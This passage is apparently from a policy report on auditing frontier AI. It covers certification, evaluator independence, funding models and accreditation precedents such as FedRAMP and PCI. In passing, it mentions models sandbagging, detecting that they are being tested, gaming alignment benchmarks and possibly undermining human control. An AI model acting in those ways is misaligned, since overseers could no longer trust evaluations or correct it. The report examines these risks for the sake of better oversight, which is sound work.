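For a frontier model, the same package would leave the most serious questions open. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists outside tests for harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception, and for answers outside the agent's job. A company can meet some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. The work the assessors describe doesn't include removing the underlying model's safeguards to test how well it can hack, looking for sandbagging, or examining what a developer does with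 models it hasn't released.

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in October to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). These certificates address business risks, such as an agent leaking data or insulting a customer. An agent that does neither could still run on a model that is very useful to a hacker.

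IEEE CertifAIEd, an ethics certification from the engineers' association IEEE, covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These criteria suit a system that decides who gets a loan, but they don't measure a general-purpose model's ability to attack a network.

### Why certificates go stale

The network claim could become false without anyone retraining the model. The developer might give it a tool that scans for open ports, or loosen a filter because customers complained about refusals. Either change could turn a model that explains attacks into one that helps carry them out. Retraining can make earlier results out of date within weeks, as the British institute found when it retested Mythos. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

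An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-changing things like governance once or twice a year, and again after each major training run, release or incident. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as filters and settings. Each certificate would list the model version, safeguards and uses on which it was based, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if any of those changed materially. Under a similar rule in aviation, a company must apply to amend its approval if it makes changes that take it outside the requirements.

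It is difficult to decide which changes are material, and the field has no agreed threshold. If every edit to a model's instructions suspended the certificate, it would hardly ever be valid. Leaving the decision to the developer would give it a reason to call its changes minor. One answer is to fix the triggers in advance. The network certificate might lapse whenever the developer adds a tool that can contact other machines, or whenever the model's score on a short automated hacking test rises by more than an agreed amount. The test would have to be replaced regularly, or developers would tune their models to it.

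### Is it too early to audit?

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of this is premature, although she accepts that verifying safety claims is a valuable aim (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity). She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She finds the companies' safety claims too imprecise to confirm or refute, and says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

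She wants more evidence first. Evaluators would work like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk and creative ways to test them, and would publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Companies could then copy one another's methods and find out whether they worked. Outside scientists, who don't profit from faster AI development, could take part in arguments about standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators were good, which is hard when they see only a verdict.

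The accountants' own rules support her view. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner asked to confirm that a model will never resist human control should refuse, because suitable criteria don't exist. Some supporters of auditing share her doubts about the science. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She called the attempt to evaluate several AI agents working together "a mess." The proposal also acknowledges that auditors have no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier systems.

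Brown agrees that the lack of criteria is the main obstacle, but he thinks everything else needed for audits is in place. His evidence is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, auditors coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risks. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria and each firm had to work out its own from the text of the law. Brown's firm audits algorithms and trains auditors, so he has an interest in the answer, but he is candid about the difficulties auditors had.

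The precedent suggests that auditors can start with claims that don't depend on unsolved science. An auditor with enough access can already check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and published all the results, whether anyone overrode the release rules, and whether the model on sale is the one that evaluators tested. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors has that job. Kim and colleagues tried an assurance procedure on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation system, and it found problems specific to each. This shows that outsiders can examine ordinary AI systems methodically, but it is weak evidence about frontier models, which are far more complicated and may detect that they are being tested.

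Auditing may also help with the vagueness that Cotra complains about. An auditor who can't accept "the system is safe" has to ask what the developer means, and the developer must then give a precise claim or go without an audit opinion. METR did a little of this in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind its argument about sabotage.

Cotra acknowledges that her alternative also has a practical limit, because developers will redact some of the evidence, as Anthropic did weeks later with METR's report on accelerating research. When the public can't see the evidence, it has to rely on the opinion of someone who has seen it, and the accountants' rules on independence and documentation exist to make such opinions more trustworthy.

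An auditor could probably offer limited assurance on the network claim now, once everyone had agreed on the definitions. For claims about loss of control, Cotra seems right that there is not yet much to audit against. If audits start with procedures, people may read "audited" as "safe". Accountants have had this problem for decades because much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. METR ran into it in 2023 after its informal work on GPT-4. An auditor who confirms that a developer followed its release procedure should therefore say, just as prominently, whether anyone has established that the procedure works.

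## Who pays evaluators, and can they stay independent?

People trust an accountant's opinion partly because rules limit what the accountant may own, earn and take as a next job. AI evaluators have few such rules so far. Most also need something from the developers they examine, even if they refuse the developers' money.

### Fees, free computing and shares

Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In a post that CNBC quotes, Anthropic said this was because the work was urgent and there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". In the long term it would prefer pooled or government money. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that losing this contract would barely affect it. But it has other ties to Anthropic. In December 2025,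 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude.

That could matter under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the day Anthropic named Accenture. Its more than 100 signatories want evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, whose pay doesn't depend on their findings, and that have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture would probably fail the last condition.

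METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees by not charging any. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, but that developers have given it access and tokens (the units in which they sell a model's output). An evaluator gains little from computing it uses to test the developer's own model, but METR also uses the tokens for its research and engineering, so a dispute with a developer could slow down unrelated work.

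OpenAI compensates some outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and never ties this to the results, according to the marketing site Stan Ventures. That rules out paying for a favourable result, but an assessor may still worry that an unfavourable one would hurt their chances of getting the next contract.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing Anthropic's rival OpenAI. AEF-1 is the evaluators' standard for their own working conditions. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Even without control, a rival's investment would give Goodfire a reason to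 treat OpenAI harshly, which is also a bias.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire declined. The refusal is somewhat reassuring, but Goodfire could still accept a later offer, and its shareholders wouldn't want it to embarrass a potential buyer.

### Past and future employers

AEF-1 asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. METR answered no for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but AEF-1's question doesn't cover job talks. It also doesn't cover people who used to work or consult for a developer. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered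 OpenAI. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model.

Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. One that Bak-Coleman quotes, *PNAS*, goes back 48 months.

Credit rating agencies offer some evidence on whether the prospect of a future job affects judgement. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. But *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts later hired by investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues. Hoping for a better job can make people work harder, so a complete ban on moving might make evaluations worse. Barring evaluators from assessing a company while they are discussing a job with it would make more sense.

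A cooling-off period, which makes people wait before they move between conflicting roles, is a milder rule. Under American law, an audit firm can't audit a company if a member of its audit team took a senior finance post there within the past year. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessors. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can also screen the proposed staff for conflicts of interest. This may catch somebody who works for a rival. But OpenAI already knows which assessors it is trying to recruit, and the screening doesn't tell the report's readers, who need to know.

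Social ties are harder to write rules about. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

The evaluators are also connected to one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces much of the field's money to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many donors worry that AI could destroy humanity. He notes that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce. Agreement between METR and Transluce about a model is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators. It is hard to guess which way any bias would run. Donors who fear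 AI may welcome alarming results, while a donor with shares in an AI company would lose money from them. AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' holdings.

### Wanting to be invited back

Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the developer to give it access for each assessment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors considering an unfavourable report have to ask themselves, "Is my business going to dry up?"

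Transluce is in an awkward position because it may be writing a report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company for better access. The terms of its follow-up assessment, which should last about eight weeks, are still open. Transluce has reduced the risk to its independence by announcing the follow-up in advance, since the public would notice if a critical report came out and the second assessment never happened.

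METR and the Hugging Face investigators have acknowledged that wanting to be invited back affected what they published in their own reports. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does nothing to stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators. A rule against this would be hard to write, because a developer can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

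Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations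 and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers after an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal the alleged offence was sharing confidential company information with an outside safety organisation.

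Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the researchers shared, because it says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say OpenAI never told them. They may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have been glad to see them go.

For evaluators, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than the truth about these three. Balesni said some former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid doing it, so it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing precise rules on what staff may tell an assessor, without discussing anyone's dismissal.

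The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed up METR in November, but it agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### The Gujarat trial

Economists have tested in an experiment what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. A control group of 240 went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, which the researchers had picked at random, they changed the system:

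- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee meant to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limits, so the auditors seem to have been aiming for a passing result.

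In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the improvement came simply from the trial attracting more honest auditors.

Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew how much they polluted.

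The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment, repeat measurements and pay each contributed to the improvement. It is still the best causal evidence on this question, and the effect on honesty was very large.

These results may only partly carry over to AI. The false reports in Gujarat were easy to expose because the law set a numerical limit and a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney. A second evaluator could rerun some of METR's tests on the same model, but couldn't so easily check a judgement about whether a developer's argument is sound. Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors, and changes little if only two or three organisations can do a job. The factories cut pollution because a regulator could punish them, whereas a frontier developer that gets a bad report mostly faces bad publicity.

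### Auditors and rating agencies

The evidence from finance is mostly observational and more mixed. Moody's began charging bond issuers for credit ratings in 1970, while its competitor S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while their payers differed. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

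Evaluators that are unpaid, or paid in a different way, may help keep their competitors honest. Xia (2014) studied Egan-Jones, a small rating agency that investors pay, and found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones began rating it. If the same holds in AI, METR's work could improve the reports of evaluators that do take fees.

The best-known failure in company auditing is that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. These fees were under 1% of Andersen's revenue, so the firm could have survived losing Enron as a client, but the loss would have been harder on the Houston partners whose careers depended on it. Accenture's size likewise protects its independence only if the people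 who run the Anthropic assessment don't need Anthropic's goodwill for their own bonuses.

Enron was only one case, though, and larger studies have reached different conclusions. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked at American companies in financial distress and found no link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they wanted the fees. Koivula and Tlaie therefore overstate how settled the evidence is when they write that such incentives "systematically bias findings" in financial auditing. The pattern is more consistent in drug trials, which tend to favour a manufacturer's product when the manufacturer funds them.

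AI evaluators have reputations to protect, but nobody has yet made them pay damages for a wrong report.

### When does honesty pay?

A small calculation illustrates how these incentives interact. The numbers are invented except for the fee, which falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of audit.

Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 per assessment and hopes for four more from the same developer, worth $2 million in total. It has found a serious problem. If it reports this honestly, the chance that it loses the client rises by 60 percentage points, which costs it 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million on average. If it passes the model anyway, somebody may expose the false report later, and the evaluator will suffer a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of its other clients. Looking only at money, the evaluator does better to be honest when

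chance of exposure × penalty > chance of losing the client × future fees.

| Chance that somebody exposes a false pass | Penalty needed to outweigh $1.2 million |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | $60 million |
| 5% | $24 million |
| 20% | $6 million |
| 50% | $2.4 million |

A small evaluator can't pay $24 million. If losing $5 million would bankrupt it, a larger penalty won't deter it any more than a $5 million one, and honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 24%. Checking more of evaluators' work is therefore more useful than threatening them with huge fines.

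The other option is to reduce the evaluator's expected loss from reporting an honest fail. If a central body assigned the work, and an honest fail raised the chance of losing future assessments by only 5 percentage points, the expected loss would be $100,000. At a 5% chance of exposure, a $2 million penalty would then be enough. The Gujarat reforms combined both options, using central assignment to reduce the expected loss and repeat measurements to raise the chance of exposure.

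The calculation is too simple. Profits would be a better measure than fees, because an evaluator that loses a contract also saves the cost of doing the work. Most people also don't need a financial reason to tell the truth. METR charges nothing, so it would lose access instead of fees. Losing access could do it severe harm, because it can't study unreleased models without it. But METR is a non-profit that depends on donations and its reputation, and it would be ruined if it knowingly passed a dangerous model, so its incentives are probably better than those of a firm that depends on fees.

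### Five ways to fund the work

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Dependence that remains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer pays | The developer | Money is available at once | Fees, repeat business, access | Anthropic and Faculty |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | No fee to lose | Access; donors' views and holdings | METR, Transluce |
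| Pooled industry fund | The fund | No single developer controls the fee | Access; developers' joint influence on the fund | Proposal by Koivula and Tlaie |
| Public levy | A public body | Developers can't opt out | Political pressure | Inspection of American auditors |
| Insurer | The insurer | The payer loses money if the evaluation is wrong | The insurer's wish to sell policies | Early boiler inspection |

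Philanthropic funding already exists, and METR's recent fundraising shows that donors can pay for far more than they used to. But donors can change their minds, and Koivula and Tlaie consider such funding too unpredictable to support a whole field.

They propose that developers pay into a common fund, for example 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. As of July 2025, this was roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate those who work with a single company. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

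The weak point is who sets up the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. No single company could then cut off funding to an evaluator it disliked, but the companies might all dislike the same evaluator and cut off its funding together. If developers can leave the fund, the one with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stop paying.

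A levy solves this by making payment compulsory. After Enron, a 2002 law in the United States set up a similar arrangement by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and collects most of its money from listed companies. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the levy funds something closer to Gujarat's repeat measurements than to its central assignment of auditors. A government could also pay evaluators from taxes, as Britain does for the AI Security Institute. Either way, ministers or legislators who want a successful AI industry could pressure the body that holds the money.

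Insurers have a financial interest in accurate evaluations, because they pay if a risk turns out to be worse than the evaluator said. Insurance has supported independent inspection of machinery before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Boilers exploded one at a time, but a failure in a widely used AI model could hit thousands of customers on the same day, and an insurer that caps its payouts has little reason to study a disaster that would cost far more than the cap. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurance would need strong liability laws behind it.

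Of the five designs, the closest to what succeeded in Gujarat would be a levy or a pooled fund that assigns evaluators and pays for a second team to recheck some of their work. But all five would also need to guarantee evaluators access, because a developer could pay its full share and still refuse to show them anything useful.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei cited the banking industry as a precedent when he promised to embed evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. As Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises it, regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they reach the public. Clubic reports that Anthropic considers the comparison imperfect.

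The biggest difference is legal power. American bank examiners have a right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't dismiss them. If they find something wrong, their agency can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. METR can publish what it thinks, but Gyges objects that it has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

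National banks pay for their examiners through fees charged by their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank that dislikes a finding can't withhold the fees, but banks have sometimes been able to change regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress later abolished. A levy on AI developers would have the same flaw if they could choose among several licensed evaluators.

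Examiners also face stricter personal rules. The OCC rotates the examiners who lead its large-bank teams, normally after about five years. A senior examiner who leaves government must wait a year before taking a job with the bank. By that standard, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic should have left the assessment.

Even with all these advantages, examiners miss things. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost roughly $6 billion on a position that the examiners had failed to stop. This supports Jacob Krell's complaint that six people can't audit a frontier lab, but it also suggests that 60 might not be enough. Global Security Mag also quotes him suggesting that Anthropic add embedded staff as its models become more capable.

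Examiners can also grow too close to the banks they examine. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its bank supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. METR's team at Anthropic works alongside the people it assesses, which helps it learn things, but friendly relations could make it harder to write that a colleague's work is unsafe.

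METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its conclusions, which gives other experts at least some chance to notice if it becomes too lenient. Bank examiners' findings are mostly secret by law, so the public often learns of a problem only when the bank fails.

Banking also offers a way to measure leniency. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient to improve their job prospects, and suggested that concern for the local economy explained more of the gap. Anthropic or OpenAI could alternate two evaluators in the same way. If one kept finding fewer problems,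 readers would have a reason to ask why, even if both evaluators sincerely believed they were independent.

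## Who would accredit evaluators, and how has accreditation worked in cybersecurity?

Rules on fees, job offers and rotation only help if somebody checks that evaluators follow them. In older industries, an accreditation body checks both this and whether assessors are competent. No accreditor yet covers the organisations that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, so anybody can offer these tests.

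### From a standard to a certificate that other countries accept

Suppose a company wants to sell a bicycle helmet abroad. The foreign buyer can't test the helmet and has never heard of the laboratory that did. The usual solution has five steps:

1. A standard describes how to drop the helmet onto an anvil, and how much force may reach the head inside.
2. A laboratory runs the test. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, it must show that its methods work, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, and compare its results with other laboratories' where it can.
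3. A certifier reviews the results and issues a certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, the person who makes this decision can't be the one who did the evaluation.
4. A national accreditation body examines the laboratory and the certifier, and comes back regularly. It has to follow ISO/IEC 17011.
5. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine that one. If it passes, they recognise the accreditations it grants, so the buyer's country can accept the certificate without repeating the test.

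No higher authority oversees the accreditors, so they inspect one another. Regional groups of accreditors organise most of these inspections, and IAAC, the group for the Americas, says the groups themselves are evaluated every four years. Since January 2026 a single organisation has run the worldwide recognition arrangement, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026).

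An accreditation also covers only the tests it lists, so a laboratory accredited to test helmets can't cite that accreditation for its work on car seats.

In AI, Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on such a chain. Schellman issued the certificate, ANAB accredited Schellman, and other accreditors examine ANAB. ISO (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, such as those on auditors' competence, to the general rules for firms that certify management systems. The standard also has an annex on how much time an audit must take, which makes it harder for certifiers to win customers by offering quick audits. ISO published the standard in July 2025, about six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so certifiers were already at work before the final rules for them existed.

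Tests of dangerous abilities lack the first thing an accreditation chain needs, because there is no agreed standard for measuring how well a model can hack. An evaluator could still seek accreditation for its own method, which ISO/IEC 17025 allows if the laboratory validates it. That discipline would be useful because results from a few attempts are imprecise. For example, Mythos's 3 successes in 10 attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later rise to 6 in 10 could have been luck, judging by that test alone.

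The institute tests models itself, so it couldn't accredit other evaluators under ISO/IEC 17011, which bars accreditors from doing the kind of work they accredit. But it knows more about these tests than any national accreditation body, so it could write the criteria and another body could apply them.

### Five schemes for cybersecurity assessors

Cybersecurity is probably the closest working precedent for accrediting AI evaluators. Private firms examine other organisations' systems for a fee, and they must be approved under a scheme to do so.

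| Scheme | What the firms examine | Who admits them | What staff must prove | Who pays | Penalties for bad work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for the US government | FedRAMP, after accreditation by A2LA | Experience, professional certificates, a practical test | The cloud company | Corrective plan, then loss of recognition; permanent after the second time |
| Payment cards | Companies that handle card data | PCI Security Standards Council | Experience, two professional certificates, a background check | The company under assessment | Remediation, then revocation |
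| CREST | Whatever system the customer wants attacked | CREST, an industry non-profit | Exams, many of them practical | The customer | Investigation of complaints, loss of membership |
| CHECK | British government systems and critical infrastructure | The National Cyber Security Centre | Qualifications and security clearance | The body that owns the system | Suspension or removal |
| Common Criteria | Security products such as smartcard chips | A national scheme, usually with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Technical competence under the scheme's rules | The product's maker | Loss of the licence to test |

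Under FedRAMP and the payment card scheme, companies hire their own assessors, and they need a pass to sell their product or keep taking card payments. These two schemes also have the best-documented failures.

### The assessors who warned in private

FedRAMP approves cloud computing services for the whole American government, so that each agency doesn't have to check them separately. On paper, its current rules for assessors are strict. FedRAMP (2026) accepts assessments only from firms that it recognises, and these firms need accreditation from A2LA, an American accreditation body. A2LA checks them every year and reassesses them fully at least every two years. A firm that has advised on a cloud product can't assess the same product for the next two years. Every recognised firm must also complete at least two assessments every two years, which excludes firms that are out of practice.

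FedRAMP also has detailed requirements for assessors' staff. In a document suggesting revisions, it proposed requiring the senior assessor on each job to have at least five years' experience. Penetration testers (people who attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses) would have to take a practical exam on a vulnerable network of several servers. FedRAMP admitted in the same document that assessors had persistently submitted work below its standards. It also wanted to cut annual training from 32 hours to 24 because the firms had complained about the cost.

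The investigative news site ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud services for sensitive government data. Microsoft hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. ProPublica reports that they still recommended the product.

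FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to give such warnings in confidence, because it knew they might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. This helped FedRAMP learn about problems, but it misled anyone who read only the official report. Kratos denies that it would sign off a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the diagrams the rules required.

FedRAMP's own reviewers then spent 480 hours and 18 technical sessions trying to find out where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They gave up in October 2023. A new team reopened the review in 2024, reviewed two of the product's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway on 26 December, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation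 and that FedRAMP never told it about this finding.

If the former reviewer's account is right, better exams for assessors would not have helped, because the assessors already knew they lacked evidence. They needed to be able to say so in the report without losing the client. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disputed the plan and gave some staff extra training.

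John Bergin, who handled the matter for Microsoft, argued that FedRAMP chooses the auditors and should therefore accept their answers or take up its doubts with them. He has a point, because an accreditor that doesn't trust its own assessors' reports should discipline the assessors or stop relying on them. But FedRAMP was right not to take the reports on faith. Its reviewers checked the auditors' work, as the independent engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' measurements. FedRAMP's reviewers found the problem, but by then it was too late to refuse. The same could easily happen with an AI model that millions of people use before anyone finishes reviewing it.

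FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it authorises products at a record pace. Former staff told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp. The agency that houses it says oversight is stronger than it was.

### Breaches after a clean report

A company that handles card payments must follow a security standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded. The council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) describes how it qualifies both the firms that assess compliance and each of their assessors. The firms must carry insurance, follow rules on independence, and requalify every year.

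The PCI Security Standards Council also has a quality programme for assessors, based on eight principles. One of them, according to its *QSA Remediation Statement*, is to "uphold the best interest of the assessor client", which is the company under assessment. Shoppers whose card numbers the company stores may have different interests.

In the best-known failure, attackers stole about 100 million card numbers through the payment processor Heartland. The breach cost Heartland more than $148 million. Its assessor, Trustwave, had given it clean reports, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach*, Visa investigated afterwards and reportedly found eight violations of the standard. Two insurers that had paid Heartland a combined $30 million sued Trustwave to recover the money. In a statement quoted by International Business Times, Trustwave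 replied that its contract made clear an assessment "in no way guarantees" against a breach.

Digital Transactions reports that the retailer Target told Congress it had passed its annual card-security audit in September 2013. Attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the company that November and December.

A company can be breached after passing an assessment even if the assessor did good work. The company may have failed to maintain its defences afterwards, or the attackers may have used a method that the standard doesn't cover. Visa's findings make the second explanation unlikely for Heartland, but they don't establish whether the violations existed when Trustwave assessed the company. Breaches that an assessment prevented don't make the news, so a handful of famous failures are weak evidence of whether the scheme works on average.

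The council does sometimes punish assessors. In August 2011 it revoked the status of a firm called CSO, which had failed to correct faults in its practices to the council's satisfaction, according to Dark Reading. But card assessors are easier to catch than AI evaluators would be. Stolen card numbers turn up in fraudulent purchases, and investigators then examine the breached company's systems and can compare their findings with the assessor's report. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can't help someone make a weapon, there may be no such evidence of the mistake until someone makes one with the model's help.

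### Penetration testers and laboratories

CREST began in Britain in 2006 and now admits testing firms in many countries. CHECK is the British government's own scheme. In both, the owner of a system usually pays the tester to attack its defences, and wants the tester to find weaknesses before a criminal does. This is a much better arrangement than FedRAMP's, though it gets worse when the owner only wants a report to show to a regulator. A developer that hires outsiders to attack its safeguards before release is in a similar position to CREST's customers, but its position becomes closer to Microsoft's once it wants to quote the result in a system card.

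CREST's weak point has been its exams. In August 2020, someone posted files online that appeared to be internal notes from NCC Group, a large British testing firm, on what the exams covered. CREST opened an investigation. Leaked questions spoil AI benchmarks too. Someone would have to write new questions regularly for any exam for evaluators.

Under Common Criteria, the maker of a security product pays a licensed laboratory to examine it against an international standard, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, up to a certain depth of testing. Of the five schemes, this is the closest to the helmet chain. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the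 cost.

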